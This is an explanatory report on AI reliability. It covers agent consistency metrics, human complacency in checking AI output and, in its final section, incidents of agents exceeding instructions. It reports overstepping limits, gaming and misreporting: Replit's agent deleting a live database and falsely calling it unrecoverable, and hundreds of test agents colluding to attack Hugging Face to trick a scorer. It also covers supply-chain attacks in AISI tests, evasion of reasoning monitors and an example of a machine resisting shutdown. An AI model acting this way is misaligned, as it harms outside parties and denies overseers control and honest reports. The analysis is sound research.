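| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with and without format changes | Near the maximum |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy with and without rewording | Varies widely between models |
| Predictability | Calibration | Average confidence and actual success rate | Clearly better in recent models |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures | Better on τ-bench, not on GAIA |
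| Predictability | Brier score | Squared gap between confidence and result | Better on τ-bench |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks without a broken rule | Clearly better in recent models |
| Safety | Harm | Seriousness of the rules broken | Mostly low to moderate |

The metric for outcome consistency takes the share of runs that succeeded on a task, p, and calculates

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds on 4 of 5 runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

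Whether that agent is good enough depends on how someone uses it. If its true success rate is 80% and the runs are independent, at least one of five attempts succeeds 99.97% of the time (1 − 0.2⁵), but all five succeed only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). One success is enough for a programmer who can test five versions and keep the best, or for an attacker trying to get through. An airline that gets the same request from five customers needs all five runs to succeed, because it has to treat the customers alike. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often an agent succeeds on all of several runs, because an average doesn't show this difference.

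Over two years of new models, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while the combined reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules, though they still made mistakes with money, such as refunding too much. Their average confidence was also closer to their actual success rate, especially on GAIA, but every model was still badly overconfident on τ-bench.

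Consistency improved little. On GAIA, agents' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures also improved little. An agent that reports 70% confidence after every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk decide which results to check. On τ-bench, checking only low-confidence results would have worked no better than checking at random for most models, and modestly better for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

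In the robustness tests, agents coped well with broken tools but less well with reworded requests. The test design may partly explain this surprising result. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but according to their published outline of the code, up to three automatic retries then cleared about nine faults in ten. Only about 2% of calls still failed after the retries (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The high scores therefore don't show that agents could cope with a long outage.

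### Objections to the Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability tests would be redundant for an agent so capable that it never failed, just as a classifier that made no errors couldn't treat any group unfairly. But they expect agents to stay well short of perfection on the newest benchmarks, because researchers will keep making harder ones.

The objection is stronger than that, because capability limits how inconsistent an agent can be long before its success rate reaches 100%. If an agent's average success rate is a, its average outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at a success rate of 80%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. METR's data also support the objection. The 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon, so newer agents fail less often on tasks of a fixed length.

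However, as horizons grow, people give agents longer tasks, on which the agents fail about as often as before. A high success rate also doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures are, or show how the agent will respond to requests worded differently from those in the test. So the objection is largely right about consistency on familiar tasks, but wrong about severity and robustness.

The consistency metric can also fall when an agent improves. Suppose a weak agent always fails a certain task, and its successor succeeds four times out of five. Consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, although every user would prefer the successor. The flat trend in consistency may therefore be partly due to agents starting to succeed at tasks they used to always fail. This would also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead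 that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Both explanations could be true.

The results also come from only two benchmarks, one of which has just 26 tasks. On that benchmark, an 80% success rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so small differences between individual models mean little. The trend across 15 models is more trustworthy. The faulty tasks also distorted the results. Removing them improved the predictability scores of almost all the agents, because errors in the answer key had caused confident, correct work to be marked wrong.

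The researchers acknowledge that their metrics involve choices too. The overall score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is itself an average across outcomes, actions and resources, so whether an agent gets the same result twice makes up only a ninth of the total. Varied answers are an advantage in a brainstorming tool. The researchers reasonably left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster behind many harmless runs. They also ran each benchmark with only one kind of software around the models, and the results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much that software can matter. Readers found a mistake in how an earlier version of the paper calculated outcome consistency.

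Nobody appears to have repeated the full study with other benchmarks or newer models by November 2026. The newest models in it are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from April and May, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra is more consistent. The closest thing to an independent check is an analysis of repeated runs in METR's data, where the horizon for four successes in a row was less than half the ordinary one. This confirms that a single success overstates what an agent will do every time. But the runs also agreed with each other more than the Princeton results might suggest, perhaps because METR's tasks range from a few seconds to many hours and include more that are either easy or far too hard for a given agent.

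Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the standard for an agent should depend on how much it does by itself. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful coding assistant, because a programmer reviews its work before it takes effect. The same agent would be unacceptable if it issued refunds with nobody watching, or if the programmer stopped reading its code.

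## 2016 to 2026: people relying on systems that are usually right

A programmer who stops reading an agent's code has probably seen it work many times. Checking starts to feel like a waste of time after weeks of finding nothing wrong. This is the basis of an argument that an unreliable system can become more dangerous as it improves, because people use a better system for more things and check it less.

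### How improvement can increase harm

The expected harm from a system's errors is roughly

harm = uses × error rate × share of errors not caught × average severity

Suppose a company uses an AI tool to write 1,000 letters a year to its customers, and one letter in ten contains an error. The staff know this, so they read every letter carefully and catch 90% of the errors. Ten bad letters go out. Then a new version of the tool makes errors in only 2% of letters. The company uses it for 10,000 letters, and the staff, who now seldom see a mistake, catch only 20% of the errors. The number of bad letters sent rises to 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 160.

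Ten times as many letters presumably also bring more benefit, so comparing the totals isn't entirely fair. But the chance that any given letter reaches the customer with an error has also risen, from 1% to 1.6%. The tool makes a fifth as many errors per letter, but the staff let through eight times as large a share of them.

Complacency can add only a limited amount of risk per letter. At worst the staff catch nothing, which multiplies the share of errors that get through by ten. If the new version had cut the error rate to below 1%, each letter would have been safer than before even if nobody checked it. The argument is therefore strongest where people used to catch nearly everything. If the staff had once caught 99% of the errors and then stopped checking, the tool would have to make a hundredth as many errors to compensate. This assumes the errors are no more serious than before, but people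 who trust a tool may well give it more important work.

The staff also overestimate the tool, because they mostly know about the errors they catch. They caught errors in 9% of the old version's letters, close to the true rate of 10%, but they catch errors in only 0.4% of the new version's letters, where the true rate is 2%. Unless customers complain, the new version seems about 22 times better than the old one when it is only five times better, and this gives the staff another reason not to check.

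### Bainbridge's ironies

The idea is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how engineers automate what they can in industrial plants and leave the operators with the rest, which is mostly watching the machinery and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching machinery and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

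Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that alarms must do the monitoring instead. But then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working, and operators don't monitor equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

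Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. An expert who has only watched for a long time may do no better than a beginner. The expert also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, and doesn't know what the process has been doing lately. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone responding to an alarm has no time to do that, and the Uber supervisor looked up only about a second before the collision.

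Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Language models often fail in ways that are hard to notice. For example, an invented reference has the same format and tone as a real one.

Some of her remedies were fairly cheap, such as letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or having them practise on simulators. She advised against faking failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. If a process could fail within seconds with unacceptable consequences, and no reliable automatic response existed, she thought nobody should build it. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might need the most operator training.

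*Ironies of Automation* is an argument that draws on earlier studies, and some of its claims are hard to test, but it has lasted well. Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persisted. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies them to people who supervise AI agents in offices. Most documents can wait while somebody reads them, so having to take over suddenly is less of a problem for office workers than for plant operators, but inattention and loss of skill are just as possible.

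### Chapman's argument

*Gradient Dissent*, the companion text to David Chapman's *Better without AI*, focuses on neural networks, which the notes to the authorised audiobook, Chapman (2024), call "unfixably unreliable". The podcast Fluidity, which carries the audiobook, summarises another chapter as arguing that current AI can do amazing things but is extremely error-prone and therefore unsafe.

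Chapman thinks neural networks are dangerous because they are powerful and nobody understands them, which isn't quite the same as saying they work too well to be safe. In his account, researchers don't understand the systems they build because they try one mechanism after another without a theory to guide them, and people then use these systems widely without adequate safeguards. Bainbridge's point that success makes people stop watching would add to the danger, but Chapman's argument doesn't depend on it.

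"Unfixably" applies to networks trained by back-propagation, not to AI in general. According to Fluidity's summaries, Chapman thinks quite different methods could plausibly fix the defects of text generators, and that specialised systems for particular technical tasks are probably feasible, useful and safe. He wants AI to meet the standards of engineering, which requires understanding how a running system does its task. He thinks this is possible at least for image classifiers, which in his view get their power from checking for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns at once. But he thinks present AI does more harm than good and that people should shut it down.

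The word "unfixably" is the hardest part to defend. Recent models give fewer wrong answers and break fewer rules than their predecessors, so some of the unreliability was evidently fixable. Chapman's practical worry could still be right, because harm can grow if use spreads faster than errors decline. Experiments are needed to find out whether people also check the answers less.

### Experiments on checking

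The experiment closest to the argument is *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), a working paper by the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each assess the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, using applications that didn't state it directly. He gave some recruiters recommendations from an AI system, whose quality he varied at random. The recruiters with the better system spent less time on each application and followed its recommendations more readily. They were less accurate overall than the recruiters with the worse system, who put in more effort and learned when to overrule it. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

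The argument about complacency predicts the drop in effort. The drop in accuracy goes beyond what the argument predicts, and one working paper is not enough reason to expect it everywhere. If a system is good enough, people who simply accept its advice will do better than people who question it.

Experiments in medicine have measured how often doctors accept wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. Even the most experienced group did far worse on these mammograms than it would have by ignoring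 the suggestions.

In a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues published as a preprint in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received correct advice throughout, and the other half received advice with errors that the researchers had deliberately put into three of the cases. The doctors with the faulty advice scored about 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 21). All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, which included evaluating its output critically.

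Both medical experiments show that doctors who check an AI's results can't be relied on to catch nearly all the errors. They don't show that doctors would be better off without AI, because they compare good advice with bad advice and include far more bad advice than a good system would give.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging trial, in which 127 law students did six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a tool that looks up legal sources, or with no AI. Both kinds of AI made the students much faster and improved the quality of most of their work. The work they did with o1-preview contained more invented material than the work they did alone. The look-up tool supplies real sources, which leaves fewer errors for people to catch, and the work students did with it contained about as little invented material as the work they did alone.

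### Experiments on loss of skill

People can't check work well if they no longer know how to do it. The study most often cited for this loss of skill is by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before its introduction with 648 they did without it afterwards. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

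This is worrying because the doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. But the study was observational, so something else may also have changed, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. This is more plausible because doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which is also lower than the rate before the AI arrived. Either the AI helped surprisingly little or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

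In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised experiment they ran for Anthropic. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks using a Python library that was new to them, with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill that somebody supervising an AI programmer needs most. The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

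Programmers who had the assistant write the code tended to score badly, while those who asked it to explain things did about as well as the group without AI. They chose these approaches themselves, so the keener learners may simply have asked more questions. The experiment also measured only what people learned in about an hour. It is good evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, but it doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have.

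### Invented citations in court

Courts provide the best public record of people failing to check a language model. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited several cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Newspapers around the world covered the story, and since then lawyers have had little excuse for not knowing that ChatGPT can invent cases.

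By the spring of 2026, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 1,000 court decisions that found, or strongly implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Many of these people were representing themselves, but some were lawyers.

The database leaves out errors that nobody caught, which is the same problem the staff had when they judged a tool by the mistakes they noticed. We also can't calculate an error rate from the count, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI.

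Some errors also appeared in judges' rulings. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained false quotations or other invented details. Both later told the US Senate that staff members had used AI in drafting them and that the rulings had gone out without the usual review.

Checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes in a legal database. These errors show that people sometimes don't check even when it is easy and they have strong reasons to, including the risk of fines and public embarrassment. They are presumably no more careful about errors that are harder to find, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument.

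### Systems that never worked

People also trust systems without evidence that they work. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Deborah Raji and colleagues (2022) argued that people debating AI too often assume that deployed systems do what their makers claim. Many don't, and debates about their ethics can distract from this simpler problem. The paper sorts the failures into four groups.

- Impossible tasks, which no system could do because the idea makes no sense or the necessary data don't exist.
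- Engineering failures, such as a badly designed model, a mistake in building it or a missing safety feature.
- Failures after deployment, when a system meets unfamiliar conditions, an attacker or people who use it in unexpected ways.
- Communication failures, in which a maker exaggerates or misrepresents what a system can do.

Software meant to recognise criminals from photographs of their faces belongs in the first group. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced a program that they said could do this with 80% accuracy and no racial bias. Whether someone is a criminal depends on the law, the police and the courts as well as on what the person did. None of this is visible in a face, so better training can't supply the missing information.

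The medical-records company Epic sold hundreds of US hospitals a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, after hospitals had been using the system for years, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The system had missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it had raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

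Complacent users, who trust a system because it has usually been right, need help to keep checking it, but a system that people trust because of a sales pitch needs to be tested before anyone uses it. Raji and colleagues wanted regulators to apply existing consumer-protection and product-liability law to such products. The sepsis model was also a statistical formula much simpler than a deep network, so its failure isn't evidence that deep learning doesn't work. It is evidence that a system can be widely used without working, so an AI company's customer numbers don't establish that its product works.

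### Weapons without human approval

When a system is fully autonomous, no person checks its decisions, so the share of errors not caught in the harm formula becomes 100%. Full autonomy was part of a public dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which wanted to be free to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involvement. His reason was that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough.

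Amodei supported partly autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he said that proper safeguards for fully autonomous weapons didn't yet exist, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making AI reliable enough for them. Companies rarely say this about their own products. His position is very close to the hazard claim, since it describes systems that are capable enough for a customer to want them in weapons but too unreliable for that use.

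Putting a person back in the loop would help only if that person actually checked the targets. Someone who has approved several hundred correct targets in a row may approve the next one without much thought. The experiments with doctors and recruiters didn't involve life-or-death decisions under fire, so they can't be used to estimate soldiers' error rate, but they give no reason to think that a formal right to refuse is enough.

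### When less checking is reasonable

Sometimes people are right to stop checking. Suppose a careful check of a letter costs the company £1 in staff time and catches 90% of errors, and each bad letter costs £20 to put right. With the old version's 10% error rate, checking a letter saves £1.80 on average (0.9 × 0.1 × £20), so it is worth the £1. With the new version's 2% error rate, it saves only 36p. If the staff checked the old version's letters but don't check the new one's, the share of customers who get bad letters doubles from 1% to 2%, but the company's average cost for checking and errors together falls from £1.20 per letter to 40p.

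Whether everyone is better off depends on who pays for the errors. If the customer loses the £20, the company saves its £1 and has no reason to count the customer's loss. The calculation also changes if one letter in 10,000 contains an error that costs £100,000, because that adds £10 to the average loss per letter. People are unlikely to learn about errors that rare from their own experience.

People do learn from the errors they see, but they sometimes overreact. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing that the algorithm was more accurate. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the worse system learned from its errors more usefully. People can learn when to check a system if its errors are frequent and visible enough, but a better system makes fewer errors to learn from.

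Critics of AI can also forget how many errors people make without it. *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)* argues that AI makes better and more consistent decisions than people do alone, for example when judging which prisoner to release or which patient is most likely to recover. Somebody has to make these predictions, and without data they would often depend on gut feeling. But consistency also has a drawback, because hospitals that use the same software may all make the same mistake, where their doctors would have made different ones.

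The right comparison is between people using AI, including any complacency it causes, and people working without it. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a person to a more accurate system therefore often made the results worse, perhaps because people overruled the system when it was right.

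Breast-cancer screening in Sweden is the best example of a benefit that holds up in this comparison. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual arrangement, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to one in which AI marked suspicious areas and sent most of the low-risk images to a single radiologist. In the final results, from January 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings with AI, and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the new arrangement was no worse, and it did. Radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. The figure of 1.55 already includes any cancers they missed because they trusted the AI too much. But the women were scanned in 2021 and 2022, and the radiologists had learned to read mammograms without AI, so the trial can't show how well people who have always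 worked with AI will read them.

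## 2025 to 2026: agents that exceed their instructions

When a doctor accepts wrong advice from an AI system, the system has usually just made a mistake. To finish a job, some agents have instead gone beyond what they were permitted to do, often with considerable skill. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on an outside company.

If such failures are accidents, they should become rarer as agents improve. But an agent that steadily pursues a wrong goal may become more dangerous, because it will pursue that goal more effectively.

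### Competence as the danger

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that people should worry about machines' competence, not about malice or consciousness. A machine that pursues a fixed objective will use whatever means work, including means its designers forgot to rule out. One of his examples is a robot assigned to fetch coffee. It can't do that if somebody switches it off, so preventing shutdown serves its objective, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

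This would matter less if training reliably instilled the goal developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it doesn't, because gradient descent selects for behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes. People ended up with a taste for sugar and sex, which helped them do that at the time, and later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Their intelligence made them better at satisfying these tastes without making them care more about spreading their genes.

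The comparison is loose, since developers can test and retrain a system, which evolution couldn't do. But researchers have seen the same thing on a small scale. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles well, so its skill carried over to the new levels but the intended goal didn't. Both "get the coin" and "go right" fit the training levels perfectly, just as different epidemic models can fit the same early case counts.

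The agent in the video game also kept failing in the same way. If a very capable system had a wrong goal, it would know the best way to reach that goal and would seldom have a reason to do anything else, so its failures should show a similar consistency, which researchers can measure.

### Splitting the error in two

Sohl-Dickstein pointed out in 2023 that fears of this kind assume a superintelligent AI would also be "supercoherent", meaning that all its behaviour would serve one goal. He wrote that people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet but are a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-undermining behaviour.

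He later helped to test the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average result and the right one, so it captures mistakes that the model repeats. Variance captures how much the results scatter around their average from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

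error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions many times, and a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The first model always gets the same four questions wrong and the other six right. On each of those four, its average is 0 instead of 1, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 0. On every question, the second model picks the same wrong option 40% of the time and the right answer otherwise. Its average is 0.6, so its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

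| Model | Bias², ten questions | Variance, ten questions | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Erratic | 10 × 0.16 = 1.6 | 10 × 0.24 = 2.4 | 4 | 0.6 |

Both models are wrong 40% of the time. A majority vote over many runs would correct nearly all the mistakes of the model whose errors vary between runs, but none of the mistakes of the model that repeats the same errors. Unlike the Princeton group's consistency metric, error-incoherence describes only the errors, so it can rise while a model gets more answers right.

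Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives.

The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors became. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median for that question had substantially less consistent errors than the shorter runs, although their accuracy was similar. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer nearly every time.

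Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The group also trained small networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to get there steadily.

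Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Neither averaging nor a majority vote helps with actions that an agent can't undo.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AIs coherently pursuing goals that nobody trained them to pursue. They imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They made an exception for reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what people wanted. If training rewards the wrong thing, they wrote, bias could dominate the errors of very capable models.

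### Objections to error-incoherence

In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter thought the main result was trivially true, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But more mistakes aren't automatically less consistent ones. If a model passes a test with probability p, then

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

These add up to 1 − p, so the error-incoherence on a single pass-or-fail test is p. Making that test harder lowers p and makes the errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues scored software repair this way, so the rise in error-incoherence they found there wasn't an automatic result of harder tests. On the longer tasks, more of the error must have come from tests that the models sometimes passed.

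A more serious problem is that error-incoherence compares runs with each other, while Russell's argument is about whether the actions within a run serve a common end. Suppose an agent does its job properly in 99% of runs and carries out the same harmful plan in the other 1%. By the same formula, its error-incoherence is 0.99, so nearly all its error counts as scatter, even though every harmful run was purposeful throughout.

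The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar objection. Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. According to the post, such a high error-incoherence is no reassurance that the model won't pursue goals against people's interests. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments. He is right that less bias is better, but a falling total error can still contain a small, consistent and very harmful part that neither the total nor the error-incoherence ratio would show.

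Researchers also need a known target to measure bias, such as the right answer to an exam question, so they can't measure it when they don't know what goal a model has. A model that behaved well whenever somebody tested it would show no bias. The forum post adds that the smallest networks in the step-by-step experiment had a large bias because they lacked skill, which is different from having the wrong goal. The group ran its experiments in the summer of 2025, with models weaker than the agents involved in the incidents of 2026.

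One of the paper's authors accepted some of the criticism, agreeing that "coherence" was a confusing name for the consistency of errors across samples and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. A commenter who defended the paper still considered it extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be prone to confusion rather than scheming. That seems about right. The finding about long tasks looks solid for the models tested, but it is weak evidence about agents with goals that nobody has measured.

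Real incidents are messier than experiments but more relevant. A rough way to classify them is to ask whether the failure helped the agent towards some goal, and whether the agent kept pursuing that goal when something blocked it. A failure that served no goal was probably an accident.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate customers' test databases from their live ones automatically.

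This was probably an accident. Deleting the records didn't help to build the application, and there is no sign that it served any other purpose. The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked", but a language model's account of its past behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. Nobody reran the same situation repeatedly, so we can't tell whether the agent would have deleted the database usually or only rarely.

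### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. It meant each agent to work in isolation, and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents made contact with each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. During the main period of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active in the group quickly joined in.

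Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Stealing answers mattered less, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, and estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The main model was one that OpenAI used internally.

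This is the clearest case of a wrong goal. On an ordinary task, an agent that aims to solve the problem honestly may behave exactly like one that aims for a passing score. If the task is impossible, the honest agent should report failure, but the other has a reason to cheat. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. When one approach didn't work, the group tried others, and it kept doing this for days.

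The agents broke into Hugging Face to get a good mark, not to gain power, so this wasn't the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. But it follows the pattern of Russell's argument, because the agents pursued a goal nobody gave them when it seemed useful for achieving the one they had.

The attack also resulted partly from a mistake. The agents found a general way to cheat within about four hours, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their results. Much of their later effort, including the attack, was an attempt to get around this nonexistent check. Had they known there was no check, they might have pursued the same goal by cheating quietly and left Hugging Face alone. Accidents and wrong goals are therefore harder to separate than the formula for error suggests.

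Trying to maximize a score doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour. Several risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and the investigators noticed that agents were generally inclined to help "peers". Most participants joined after reading what other agents had written, so the attack is statistically closer to one incident than to 700, and it doesn't show how likely an agent working alone would be to do the same.

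The evidence about motive has limits too. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A model's written reasoning may also be incomplete. In later tests, OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitoring of their reasoning, mostly when testers instructed them to.

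It is also unclear how the agents acquired the goal. Rewarding them for passing automatic tests is an obvious possible cause, but the investigation didn't cover their training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

### Tests at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models and gave them internet access. AISI found that in 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

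According to OpenAI, the instructions listed which systems were in scope and named several that weren't, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI regards this omission as a possible contributing cause. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI also said the agent had persistently pursued its assigned objective. The agents had the goal they were supposed to have, but they broke a limit that nobody had fully stated. It is impossible to tell whether they misread what they had permission to do or cared about the objective and not about the limit.

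AISI then looked for this behaviour before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which other language models simulated the whole environment. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

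Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. When AISI tried stricter instructions that limited the task to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

These attacks took many coordinated steps, so they weren't random slips. Yet if every run had used the same task, the pass-or-fail formula would give an error-incoherence of about 0.71 for Astra and about 0.94 for Sol, meaning that both models' failures would count as mostly random variation.

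Astra attacked despite clearer instructions, which is evidence of a wrong goal. AISI's main caveat is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. If it took its victims to be fictional, it may have treated attacking them as part of the exercise. Greater skill could also explain part of the increase since Sol, because the 29.2% counts only completed attacks, and a weaker model may try and fail. So this case can't be decided either, though a wrong goal seems more likely.

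The 29.2% rate comes from a test that AISI designed using earlier incidents and ran with the safeguards meant to block such attacks switched off, so it doesn't measure how often they happen in everyday use. On more ordinary tasks, the comparison between the two models reverses. OpenAI's own evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The security company Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that a simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

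| Measurement | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating in AISI's hacking tests | 11.4% | 12.6% | Not tested |
| Runs with a completed attack in AISI's simulation | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Serious flags per 10,000 simulated tasks | No figure | About 13 | About 6 |

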